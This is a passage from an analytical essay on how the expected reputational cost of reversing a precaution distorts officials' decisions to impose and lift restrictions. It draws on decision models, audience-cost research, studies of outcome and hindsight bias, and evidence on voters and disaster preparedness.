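Staying silent now also puts the regulator's reputation at risk. If the regulator thinks the chance of danger is *p*, its expected standing is 0.60*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*) if it acts and 0.20*p* + 0.56(1 − *p*) if it stays silent. The two are equal when *p* is almost exactly one half. Fear of missing a real harm therefore makes silence less attractive, but a regulator that thinks only of its reputation will still wait until the danger is more likely than not, which is usually much too late for a drug that might be killing people.

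The break-even chance also depends on how often missed harms come to light. If only half of them do, it rises to about 63%. An unsafe product that causes a few extra cases of a common disease may never be traced, while a product's return to the shelves is widely noticed. Observers who understood this would infer less from a regulator's silence, because they would know that some competent regulators were keeping quiet on purpose, and that would change the numbers again. The example covers only the first step of this reasoning, not a full equilibrium.

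Better detection of missed harms does not encourage the regulator to lift a precaution. In the new version, keeping a precaution of uncertain worth leaves the regulator at 0.41, while lifting it as unnecessary still leaves the regulator at 0.17. The gap is slightly larger than before.

### Punishing on purpose

The observers in this example only draw conclusions, but citizens might also punish a reversal deliberately, to change what leaders do next time, even if they learned nothing from it about anyone's ability. In *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2019) ask what punishment citizens would choose if they could commit to it in advance. In their model, all leaders are equally able, and citizens don't care about consistency for its own sake.

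A leader privately learns the country's chance of winning a war and can either accept the existing division of territory or demand more. If the leader demands more, the opponent offers a settlement or fights. The leader suffers less from war than the average citizen does, and so may be too willing to fight. Citizens decide how likely they are to keep the leader in office after each outcome: no crisis, a settlement or a war.

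Under the best rule for citizens, a leader who starts a crisis and then settles is always less likely to stay in office than one who never started it, because this penalty raises the opponent's offer. Within limits, the opponent offers a share of the territory equal to the lowest chance of winning at which leaders start crises, plus its own cost of war. If that cost is equivalent to a tenth of the territory and leaders start crises whenever they have at least a 40% chance of winning, the opponent offers half the territory. If the penalty deters every leader with less than a 60% chance from starting a crisis, the offer rises to 70%. Citizens therefore gain by punishing settlements, even though they want some crises to end in one.

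The existing division of the disputed good and the cost of war determine whether citizens should also treat a leader who settles worse than one who fights. Ashworth and Ramsay point out that scholars often treat the two penalties as interchangeable. For an official with a precaution, one penalty affects the choice to start it and the other affects the choice to stop it.

Little of this reasoning applies to a volcano, because officials cannot bargain with it. A penalty for lifting restrictions might still make officials more careful about imposing them, but citizens would suffer more harms that officials missed, with no bargaining advantage to make up for it. The argument has more force against a company. A manufacturer that knows the regulator acts only on strong evidence may withdraw a product as soon as the regulator raises a concern.

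### Managers who stick to a bad project

Earlier research on business managers reached similar conclusions using a different method. In *Commitment in an Experimenting Society*, Barry Staw and Jerry Ross (1980) asked practising managers and students of business and psychology to rate an administrator described in a short case. In some versions, the administrator stuck to one course of action through repeated bad results. In others, the administrator dropped an approach that wasn't working and tried another. The ending also varied, so either kind of administrator could eventually succeed or fail.

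The administrator who persisted and eventually succeeded got the highest ratings, higher than the separate effects of persistence and success would predict. The effect was strongest among practising managers. This should worry an official more than the survey results on the general public, because the people who decide on promotions are mostly managers too. However, the administrator in the story still had a problem to solve, and changing approach meant admitting that the last attempt had failed. Lifting a precaution because the danger is absent doesn't have to look like an admission of failure.

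Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, show why a manager might keep a bad project going without committing the sunk cost fallacy, which is the mistake of continuing with something because of what it has already cost. The manager chooses a project and later learns privately that another would do better. Switching would benefit the firm, but it would also reveal that the manager's original judgement was poor, and the manager's future pay depends on what employers think of that judgement. If the damage to reputation outweighs the manager's share of the gain from switching, the manager stays with the original project. Observers who know only how much the firm has already spent may mistake this for the sunk cost fallacy.

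The same reasoning implies that a successor can switch freely, since abandoning someone else's project reveals nothing about the successor's own judgement. Researchers could test this for precautions by checking whether restrictions end unusually often soon after the official who imposed them leaves.

In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole (1996) model how managers who want to seem quick to learn behave over time. Able managers get more accurate private information, so they are right to react to it more strongly, and a newcomer who wants to look able overreacts. Later, a large change of course would suggest that the earlier information was wrong, so the same person becomes too reluctant to respond to new evidence.

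A small calculation shows why both distortions benefit officials. Suppose the severity of hazards varies around a known average with a standard deviation of 1. An able official's reading of the evidence is typically off by 0.5, and an ordinary official's by 1. Both know how reliable they are and weigh their readings accordingly.

| | Able official | Ordinary official |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance of the first estimate from the average | 0.89 | 0.71 |
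| Typical revision after a second, equally good reading | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Able officials make bolder first estimates and revise them less. An ordinary official who wants to seem able therefore has an incentive to overreact at first and then revise very little. If a hazard looks bad at first but turns out to be mild, the resulting restriction is too severe and lasts too long.

Prendergast and Stole's model and the example of the two regulators thus differ on how ambitious officials first respond to a possible danger. In the example, more competent officials raise fewer false alarms, so ambitious officials keep quiet. In the model, more competent officials respond more strongly to early information, so ambitious officials may do too much. Which is closer to the truth probably depends on the job and on whether observers admire decisiveness or accuracy. In both cases, officials damage their reputations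 if they later say the danger was smaller than it seemed.

### When lifting is a sign of competence

In Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut's model, a manager can hide a mistake by continuing a bad project only because nobody else knows the project is bad. An official cannot hide a mistake this way if observers can see both what the official knew at the start and the evidence that came in later.

Suppose that, of the 240 false alarms in the example, all 40 from competent regulators came from early evidence that would have worried anybody. The ordinary regulators also had 40 of that kind, plus 160 that came from misreading harmless evidence. Observers who can see the early evidence can tell the two kinds of false alarm apart. If the evidence was worrying, there are 40 regulators of each type, so lifting the precaution leaves the belief that the regulator is competent at 0.50, where it started. If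 the evidence was plainly harmless, that belief rightly falls to zero, because only ordinary regulators misread harmless evidence.

Now suppose that competent regulators are also better at noticing their mistakes, and promptly lift 90% of their false alarms, while ordinary regulators lift 30%. Among the false alarms that rested on worrying evidence, competent regulators promptly lift 36 and ordinary ones lift 12, so the belief that a regulator who lifts promptly is competent rises to 0.75. If a regulator is still holding on when everyone can see that the danger is absent, that belief falls to about 0.13. Under these assumptions, lifting a false alarm promptly is better for a regulator's reputation than holding on.

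Observers need to see the early evidence for this to work. If they know that competent regulators lift more readily but can't tell a reasonable false alarm from a foolish one, they must count all prompt liftings together, 36 by competent regulators and 60 by others. Their belief that the regulator is competent is then 0.38, which is higher than 0.17 but below the initial 0.50, so correcting a mistake quickly only partly makes up for seeming to have made a foolish one.

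The experiments are broadly consistent with this argument, though none of them tests it directly. In the study by Levy and colleagues, citing new information and expert agreement removed the clear penalty for changing course, as one would expect if people had been penalising the president for poor judgement. The 2021 repeat, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, is harder to reconcile with the argument because it found no penalty for backing in, even though backing in should also have suggested poor initial judgement. Perhaps respondents assumed that something had changed.

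A strict version of the argument can't explain why the stock phrase that Evers and colleagues tested reduced the penalty, because the phrase gives a rational observer no evidence of competence. Either people are more generous than the rational observer in the example, or they trusted the survey's summary more than they would trust a politician. An official who relies on such a phrase is assuming that people are generous.

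Observers can see much more about some precautions than others. Given the engine manufacturers' advice in April 2010, closing the airspace revealed little about the regulators' judgement, and reopening it after engine tests need not have revealed much more. A drug regulator acting on a company's confidential data is in a worse position. Outsiders see it suspend the drug and then lift the suspension, but they can't tell whether the early evidence would have worried anybody else, so 0.17 may be the fairest estimate they can make.

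## How a cost of reversal distorts the choice to start and to stop

A small decision model can show how far an expected reversal cost, *c*, shifts an official's choices to impose a precaution and to lift it. The model takes *c* as given, regardless of how much of it is punishment for inconsistency and how much is for incompetence.

Suppose a product is dangerous with probability *p*, and a dangerous product does harm *H* in every period it is unrestricted. A restriction prevents all of the harm and costs *k* per period, which is less than *H*. After one period everyone learns whether the product is dangerous. *T* periods then remain before the matter lapses, perhaps because a newer product replaces this one. An official who lifts the restriction before the matter lapses suffers a penalty *c*. *H*, *k* and *c* are in the same units, so an official with a *c* of 6 would accept 6 units of public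 harm to avoid the penalty.

### When to start

It is easiest to work backwards from the moment the truth comes out. If the danger is real, the official keeps the restriction for the remaining periods, at a cost of *kT*. If the danger is absent, the official can either lift the restriction and pay *c*, or keep a useless restriction until the matter lapses and pay *kT*. The official picks the cheaper of the two, and *m* stands for its cost. Then:

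expected cost of restricting now = *k* + *pkT* + (1 − *p*)*m*

expected cost of waiting = *pH* + *pkT*

The term *pkT* appears in both lines because an official who waits will still restrict a real danger from the second period on. It cancels, and restricting now is the cheaper choice when

*p* > (*k* + *m*) / (*H* + *m*)

The right-hand side is the starting threshold. The table shows this threshold for a harm of 100 and a restriction that costs 10 per period.

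| Periods left once the truth is out (*T*) | Reversal cost (*c*) | Response to a false alarm | Starting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Lift | 0.10 |
| 1 | 6 | Lift | 0.151 |
| 1 | More than 10 | Keep | 0.182 |
| 10 | 50 | Lift | 0.40 |
| 10 | More than 100 | Keep | 0.55 |

When only one period remains, the penalty has a limited effect. An official can always keep the restriction for that period at a loss of 10, so the threshold stops rising once *c* reaches 10. When *c* is above 10, the official keeps the restriction even when they know it is needless.

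With ten periods left, keeping a restriction in place would cost 100, so an official who expects a penalty of 50 for lifting it will lift it as soon as the alarm proves false. The penalty still does damage, because it leads the same official to do nothing about a danger with a 30% chance of being real, accepting an expected harm of 30 in the first period to avoid a restriction that costs 10. Looking only at how the official handles false alarms would miss this. Prompt lifting is therefore poor evidence that officials don't fear the penalty, since those who do may have imposed very few restrictions in the first place.

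The official in this model gives public harm its full weight and then adds *c*. An official who gave public harm and expense only half their weight would act as if *c* were twice as large.

### When to stop

Evidence often stays inconclusive. Suppose that one period remains, no more evidence will arrive in time, and the official now puts the chance of danger at *q*. Keeping the restriction costs *k*. Lifting it costs *c* plus an expected harm of *qH*. The official should therefore lift only if

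*q* < (*k* − *c*) / *H*

With no reversal cost, this lifting threshold is 0.10. It falls to 0.04 with a reversal cost of 6, and at 10 or more, no evidence is good enough to justify lifting the precaution.

So the same penalty of 6 raises the starting threshold from 0.10 to 0.151 and lowers the lifting threshold from 0.10 to 0.04. Suppose officials in two countries agree that a product has an 8% chance of being dangerous. One country restricted it last year, when the evidence looked worse, and the other never did. Neither country has a reason to change its policy, so the product stays off the shelves in one and on sale in the other.

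Setting 0.151 against 0.04 overstates the gap somewhat, because the two figures belong to different moments. Here are both thresholds at each moment, still with a reversal cost of 6:

| | Start above | Lift below |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods left, truth comes out after the first | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| One period left, no more evidence to come | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The gap is about 0.06 in both rows, or roughly *c* / *H*, but it covers a different range in each. If the truth will come out soon, an official who keeps a doubtful restriction will probably have to lift it next period and incur the penalty then, so waiting gains little. If no more evidence is coming, the official can avoid the penalty altogether by letting the matter lapse. The penalty therefore delays lifting most when the evidence stays unclear, and discourages starting most when the truth will come out soon.

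Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed this pattern in a model of a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it, while the price of its product changes at random. The firm does best with two trigger prices. It should enter only when the price exceeds its running costs plus the interest on the cost of entry, and leave only when the price falls below its running costs minus the interest on the cost of exit. Between the two triggers, the firm stays as it is, whether idle or active. Dixit found that this dependence on history, called hysteresis, was significant even when the costs of entry and exit were small.

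Small costs can matter this much because a firm that moves today gives up the chance to see where the price goes tomorrow, and may have to pay to move back. An official who gets new evidence every week is in a similar position. The model above assumes the official learns the truth all at once, so it probably understates how long a small penalty could keep such an official from changing policy.

But a firm's exit cost is real money, so it is sensible for the firm to delay to avoid it. An official's *c* is mostly a loss of standing, and the public bears the delay but saves nothing from it. Some costs of lifting a restriction do fall on everybody, such as moving aircraft and crews back into position and perhaps grounding them again. Those costs would justify a gap between the thresholds even for an official with no reputation to lose.

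### Keeping the choice open

Part of the value of a precaution is that it leaves the decision open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can reduce the net benefit of an activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. In a closely related result published the same year, Claude Henry found that someone who expects to know more later should make fewer irreversible commitments now.

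OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Clearing is irreversible, whereas preserving the forest for one period leaves both choices available in the next. Preserving it in both periods is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If the odds are even, committing now to preserve it in both periods is worth 190 on average. Preserving it now and choosing later is worth 230, because the owner can still clear the forest if it turns out to hold nothing valuable. Clearing it at once is therefore the better choice only if it is worth more than 230, rather than more than 190.

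People seem to respond to this consideration. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) gave laboratory subjects a series of portfolio and investment decisions and found strong support for Henry's prediction. However, the subjects had no public to face if they changed course.

In the model so far, an official who waits can still restrict the product later. Some harms don't allow this. Traeger, in *What's the Option?*, counts the spread of invasive species among the irreversible changes that people cause, and a ban on importing a plant is not much use once the plant has escaped into the wild. If a late restriction is useless, an official who waits risks harm in all eleven periods instead of one. With ten periods left after the first, the starting thresholds are:

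| | Lifting is free | *c* = 50 | *c* = 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late restriction still works | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| A late restriction is useless | 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.10 |

An official who can lift a restriction at no cost should restrict a possible irreversible harm at a 1% chance of danger, because a false alarm leads to only one period of unnecessary restriction. With a reversal cost of 100, the official waits for a 10% chance. This threshold is *k* / *H*, the same as if the official expected to learn nothing. Evidence still arrives, but it has no value because the official does not intend to act on it.

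The OECD points out that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, since money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and warming is hard to undo. Similarly, a reversal cost makes a precaution partly irreversible for the official, even when everyone else could drop it without losing anything.

### Blame for acting late

Observers may also punish an official who called a product safe and restricted it afterwards. Suppose this costs the official *b*. Waiting is now riskier, and the starting threshold becomes

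(*k* + *m*) / (*H* + *m* + *b*)

With ten periods left and a reversal cost *c* of 50, adding a penalty *b* of 50 for acting late lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30, so equal penalties only partly cancel. To bring the threshold back to 0.10, *b* would have to be 450, nine times the reversal cost. This is because the official incurs *b* only if the danger is real and *c* only if it is absent, and when the chance of danger is one in ten, false alarms are nine times as common as real dangers.

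The experiments on military threats show no sign of such a lopsided public. Calling a product safe and then banning it is a retreat from the riskier course, so the closest parallel is probably backing out. Levy and colleagues found that backing out reduced presidents' approval about twice as much as backing in. The public could react differently to real missed harms, because people may have died. Blame for the harm itself enters the formula in the same place as *b*, and if it is heavy enough, it pushes the threshold below 0.10 and the official restricts products too readily.

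The penalty for acting late, *b*, can cancel out the reversal cost only in the decision to start. An official who lifts a restriction and turns out to be wrong has to impose it again and may be blamed for acting late, which is another reason to keep the restriction. With two periods left, a reversal cost of 6 and a *b* of 54, the starting threshold is exactly 0.10, as it should be, but the lifting threshold drops from 0.094 to about 0.063, so officials stop too late.

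A very large *b* also backfires. Restricting a product that has proved dangerous saves 90 when one period remains. An official who expects to lose more than 90 by admitting the mistake will keep calling the product safe, just as an official with a large enough *c* will keep calling a harmless one dangerous.

### What changes under other assumptions

In this model, the official learns the truth after one period whatever they do. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* assumes instead that only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and the case for keeping options open can then disappear. Drug regulators face a similar problem when evidence about a side effect comes from patients taking the drug, because suspending the drug also stops the evidence. If the official learns nothing during a restriction, the starting threshold rises to 0.182 with one period left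 and 0.55 with ten, even if there is no penalty for lifting the restriction. An official who would never lift it has the same thresholds. The ash closure of 2010 instead sped up learning, because engineers ran test flights in response to the shutdown. A precaution that speeds up the evidence is worth imposing at a lower probability than in the model.

The reversal cost also probably varies between precautions. If observers can see the early evidence, they should be more forgiving when it looked alarming, so *c* would be smallest for the dangers that seemed most likely. The cost would then mainly discourage precautions against improbable dangers, which are the most likely to be false alarms. If *c* grows with time, as the cost of backing down does in Fearon's crisis model, an official has some reason to lift a restriction before the evidence is good enough.

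Officials can often also choose how strict to be. A warning label is easier to take back than a ban, so an official who fears reversal may start with the label even when the evidence supports a ban. Partial measures also make it harder to predict how expecting better evidence affects the first step. If the cost of reversal is proportional to how much of a measure officials undo, that expectation can make the best first step either stricter or weaker.

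An official who expects to leave before the truth comes out can ignore *c*, since a successor will be the one to lift the precaution. The model therefore applies best to agencies and to officials who expect to stay.

The argument's weakest point is that nobody knows how large *c* is in units of harm. A twelve-point loss of approval in a survey can't be converted into a value for *c*, and if the 2021 repeat of that survey is right that the loss is close to zero, both thresholds stay close to 0.10. However, the thresholds depend on the penalty that officials expect. An official who wrongly expects a penalty of 50 won't impose a restriction when the chance of danger is 30% and, with no restriction to lift, will never discover the mistake.

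### Why the largest penalties leave no record

Researchers have the same difficulty as that official. Suppose 300 officials each face a product with a 20% chance of being dangerous, with ten periods left after the first. A hundred of them have a reversal cost of 2, a hundred have 50 and a hundred have 150. Their thresholds for starting a restriction are 11.8%, 40% and 55%, so only the first hundred impose one. About 80 of those restrictions turn out to be false alarms and are lifted. A researcher who measures what those 80 officials lost finds an average penalty of 2, although the average reversal cost across all 300 is 67.

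Making the danger more likely helps only a little. At a 60% chance of danger, all 300 officials impose a restriction, but the third group never lifts it after a false alarm, because an official loses 150 by lifting it and only 100 by waiting it out. The researcher now finds an average penalty of 26 and still never observes the largest one.

In *Looking for Audience Costs*, Schultz (2001) makes this argument about international crises. Using a formal model, short case studies and simulations, Schultz shows that direct tests understate both the average audience cost and the difference between democracies and other regimes. If democratic leaders face larger costs, more of the large costs are missing from the democratic record, which makes the two kinds of regime look more alike than they are.

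This is a good reason to distrust a low observed average penalty, but it is not evidence that the true average is high. Leaders should reverse themselves less often when the penalty is larger, so researchers can try to infer its size from leaders' choices instead of from what happened to them afterwards.

Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, estimated audience costs with a structural model. They specified the game they thought leaders were playing, then looked for the costs that best explained the leaders' behaviour. This method covers costs that leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. They found audience costs in various kinds of regime, with larger ones in democracies, where the costs could be so large that a leader might prefer war to making concessions. But Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco point out that Kurizaki and Whang assumed the cost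 rises or falls in a straight line with a country's democracy score.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco instead estimated a separate cost for each country. Their data cover 179 pairs of countries in each month from 1993 to 2007. In their model, a pair is at peace, in crisis or at war each month, and each country chooses a peaceful, threatening or warlike action without knowing the other's choice. The more hostile action determines the pair's state the next month. A country incurs its audience cost if it de-escalates a dispute while its opponent does not. Countries also look ahead, so one may accept the cost today if it expects a lasting peace.

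The size of a country's audience cost affects how often it starts disputes and how often it backs down from them. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's method uses both frequencies, so it can estimate the cost for a country that never backed down, as long as that country was in at least one dispute. The method also accounts for other influences on these frequencies, including trade, military strength, and any advantage or disadvantage in escalating when the opponent does.

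The estimates could have been positive or negative, but every country's was a cost. Costs were larger on average in democracies, but democracy predicted their size only moderately well. Costs tended to be larger where the press was free or the leader was directly elected, and smaller where the country had a rival state. South Korea, Israel and India had moderate costs for democracies, perhaps because voters who live with a constant threat give their leaders more leeway.

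Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then calculated what would happen if one country in a pair had a larger audience cost, taking each country in turn. In 78% of cases the country would back down less often, and in 75% its opponent would back down more often. In 81% the country would also start more disputes, even though it would have more to lose by retreating from them. Its opponent would usually start fewer, and about two thirds of cases would be more peaceful overall.

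The finding that larger audience costs lead to more disputes is consistent with the precaution model, in which a larger reversal cost makes officials start less often. A country gains from a large audience cost because its opponent gives way, but a hazard doesn't give way. A regulator dealing with companies might behave more like the countries, and open more cases if backing down would clearly do it serious harm.

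One pair of countries, Lebanon and Israel, does resemble the precaution model, in which the two thresholds imply fewer starts and later stops. If Lebanon's audience cost were larger, both sides would be less likely to start a dispute, but the disputes that did break out would last three to four months longer. Raising the cost by one unit would make peace about 10 percentage points less likely, because the longer disputes would outweigh the fewer starts.

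These estimates depend heavily on the assumed game. They treat the cost as fixed throughout a dispute, and they don't require a leader to have said anything in public, so they may include any other reluctance to be the first to stand down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco leave open what produces the costs, and say that their figures can't be compared with the losses of approval in survey experiments. The percentages come from raising the cost in the fitted model, not from observing countries whose costs grew.

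Researchers could try something similar with precautions if they knew how likely officials thought a danger was when they imposed a restriction and when they lifted it. In the simple model, the reversal cost is roughly the gap between those two probabilities multiplied by the harm, so a gap of 0.06 and a harm of 100 imply a cost of 6. The expense of stopping and restarting would also widen the gap, so researchers would have to subtract it from the estimate before attributing the rest to fear of punishment.

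## Why observers misjudge a precaution once the outcome is known

In the model of starting and stopping, everyone learns after one period whether the danger is real. Observers often learn much less, because nobody gets hurt whether a restriction worked or was needless. To tell the two apart, they need to know what would have happened without the restriction.

Suppose a product has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If sold freely, a dangerous product would certainly injure someone within a year, but a restriction cuts the chance of an injury to 10%. After a year under the restriction with no injuries, the chance that the product is dangerous has fallen only from 20% to about 18%. An observer who forgets about the restriction will think the year has proved the product safe.

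Some later evidence can supply the missing comparison:

| Evidence | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard arrives anyway | A river rises above the old height of a levee | Exists only if the precaution leaves the hazard itself alone |
| A direct test | Engine inspections after the test flights of April 2010 | Somebody has to run it, perhaps after public interest has faded |
| People outside the restriction | The product stays on sale in a neighbouring country | The neighbour's customers may differ, and may not report mild harms |
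| Many similar cases | Flood damage in places that spent more or less on protection | Gives an average, and can't settle any single case |

How often evidence shows whether a precaution was needed depends mostly on the hazard. Forecasters nearly always find out within hours whether a tornado came, because sheltering doesn't affect the tornado. A laboratory can usually test a recalled product if asked. In medicine, the result of the option not taken usually stays unknown, as Baron and Hershey (1988) point out in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. But when no one takes a precaution and people are hurt, their injuries show that the danger was real, provided someone traces them to their cause.

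### Judging a decision by its result

Observers who can't see what a decision-maker knew can reasonably judge the decision by its result, so a false alarm could lower a rational observer's opinion of a regulator. Baron and Hershey tested whether people still judge by results when they have all the information the decision-maker had. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

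Across all the matched pairs, a good result added 0.70 points, an effect called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

The sample of twenty students was tiny, but the finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations.

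However, most people in the new sample thought that outcomes should count, so calling the effect a bias holds them to a standard they reject. The 44 who disagreed still showed a gap of 0.64. Even when the operation failed, the average rating stayed above zero, meaning that people on average still thought the decision correct. Since every respondent learned an outcome, the experiment can't show whether failure lowers ratings or success raises them.

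Taking a precaution is like choosing a safe option over a gamble, a choice Baron and Hershey studied in their third experiment. Forty students read about a man offered either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and rated his decision from −30 to 30. His decision to take the $200 scored 15.1 when he then learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, but 9.3 when he learned that he would have won the $300.

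Across all the gambles in the experiment, learning what the rejected option would have paid moved ratings by about 5 points, compared with about 10 for winning or losing a gamble the man had taken. If precautions work the same way, proof that a precaution was needless would lower people's opinion of it, though by less than a real loss would, and proof that it was needed would raise it. Neither effect would occur if there were no evidence either way.

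Another result from the same paper suggests that people can be very tolerant of needless caution. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to start treatment only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray could raise it to about 17% at most, so it can't justify treatment and isn't worth its cost and risk. The students preferred the X-ray anyway:

| | She has cancer | She doesn't |
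|---|---|---|
| **Physician orders the X-ray, which finds nothing** | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| **Physician doesn't order it** | −9.3 | −1.0 |

Even when the woman was healthy, the physician who ordered a worthless test scored about 18 points higher than the one who rightly skipped it. That gap is far larger than the effect of the outcome in either row, and the fourth experiment found one at least as large. An X-ray imposes much less on people than grounding every aircraft in the country, but these ratings are still evidence against the view that the public dislikes precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

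### Misremembering the odds

The students in those experiments knew the odds. Outside a laboratory, people have to estimate how likely a danger seemed at the time, and knowing the outcome can distort their estimate, an effect called hindsight bias. In Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students learned no outcome, while others read one of four possible outcomes, presented as the true one. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

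Students who hadn't been told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. Being told an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, but they overestimated how much they would have known without being told.

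Telling people the outcome roughly doubled, on average, the odds they thought it had beforehand. Suppose an official restricts a product that has a 15% chance of being dangerous, when the sensible threshold for restricting it is 10%. The product turns out to be harmless. If hindsight doubles the odds of "harmless", observers will think the chance of danger was only 8%, and the restriction will look like a mistake. Now suppose another official rightly leaves alone a product with an 8% chance of being dangerous, and it hurts people. Observers will put the earlier chance at about 15% and say the official should have acted.

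Hindsight probably hurts an official who missed a harm more than one who raised a false alarm. In Fischhoff's data, the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more people raised their estimate of its probability when told it had happened. If a danger has an 8% chance of occurring, harm is the more surprising result, so learning that it occurred should distort judgements more than learning that it did not.

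The evidence for hindsight bias is weaker than the evidence for outcome bias, at least in experiments like Fischhoff's. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), by Seda and colleagues, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians. It found no significant difference, and pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The doubling of the odds is therefore a rough upper estimate for events that readers have no stake in. Experiments that use stories about Gurkhas can't show whether people distort more when they are angry about a real disaster.

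### Do voters reward prevention?

If people can't see what prevention achieves, politicians should gain little from paying for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared changes in federal disaster spending within each of 3,141 counties with changes in the vote for the president's party. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for that party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect.

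Yet preparedness seemed to be excellent value. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles (about $6.7 million) was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage during the next cycle (about $49.4 million), or $7.37 saved per dollar spent. Including savings in later cycles, and allowing for interest and for projects wearing out, Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar saved about $15. The first-cycle estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a plausible range of roughly $1.60 to $13, and the researchers caution that the next project may be worth less than the average one. Even so, the government was spending $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

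This fits the idea of invisible prevention. Healy and Malhotra list the missing comparison as a possible explanation, but they couldn't test it directly. When they tested some other explanations, they found that voters ignored preparedness even when a project began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem wasn't simply that a successor got the credit. Larger projects didn't win more votes either.

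Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, for example as payments to farmers for lost crops. Collective relief such as debris removal won none, although anyone can see that a road is clear again, so visibility alone can't explain the results. Almost all preparedness spending was collective too, so voters may have been rewarding direct payments to individuals.

Felix Hartmann's *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?* offers better evidence that visibility plays some part. He asked people in rural Malawi to choose between hypothetical candidates with different disaster policies. Respondents rewarded relief more than preparedness, apparently because they doubted that preparedness would work, and Hartmann argues that they value the two equally when both are effective. People who rarely see prevention succeed have some reason for that doubt. Prevention can also suffer when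 voters are fully rational. In the model in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019), such voters can't see politicians' motives, and they re-elect incumbents at very high rates despite knowing that those incumbents spend too little on prevention.

Newer American research suggests that voters are not indifferent to disaster preparedness. A national survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. *The politics of disaster prevention* (2026) found that a majority supported prevention even when presented with counterarguments and with trade-offs involving relief, higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Respondents gave 48% to preparedness, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

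Surveys like these ask people directly about prevention, whereas a voter in 1996 may never have heard of the local levee project. That difference could explain most of the disagreement. But the 2026 paper also checked its findings against election results and concluded that voters act on these preferences, so Healy and Malhotra's result is no longer conclusive. Politicians may misjudge what the public wants. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators remain more willing to fund relief. An official who overestimates the penalty for lifting a precaution is making the same kind of mistake.

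Failing to reward prevention is much milder than punishing it. In Healy and Malhotra's data, a politician who builds an unnecessary levee gains no votes but doesn't clearly lose any either. Because a levee doesn't have to be lifted later, the study provides evidence about whether officials start precautions, but almost none about whether they end them.

### False alarms and the next warning

Weather warnings avoid the problem of the missing comparison, since everyone can see whether the storm came. They can also be used to test the worry that false alarms reduce credibility. That worry combines two claims, that people blame whoever issued the warning and that they ignore the next one. These reactions can occur separately, since someone may blame the forecaster but still take shelter, or think well of the forecaster but ignore the warning.

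Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found the most worrying evidence for the second claim. They studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Other things equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Unlike laboratory experiments, the study used real casualties. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether people took shelter, and areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast may be more dangerous for other reasons.

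In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. Salting cost money, and leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. The researchers gave different groups advice with different false alarm rates. Both very high and very low rates led to worse decisions, and slightly lowering the rate did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

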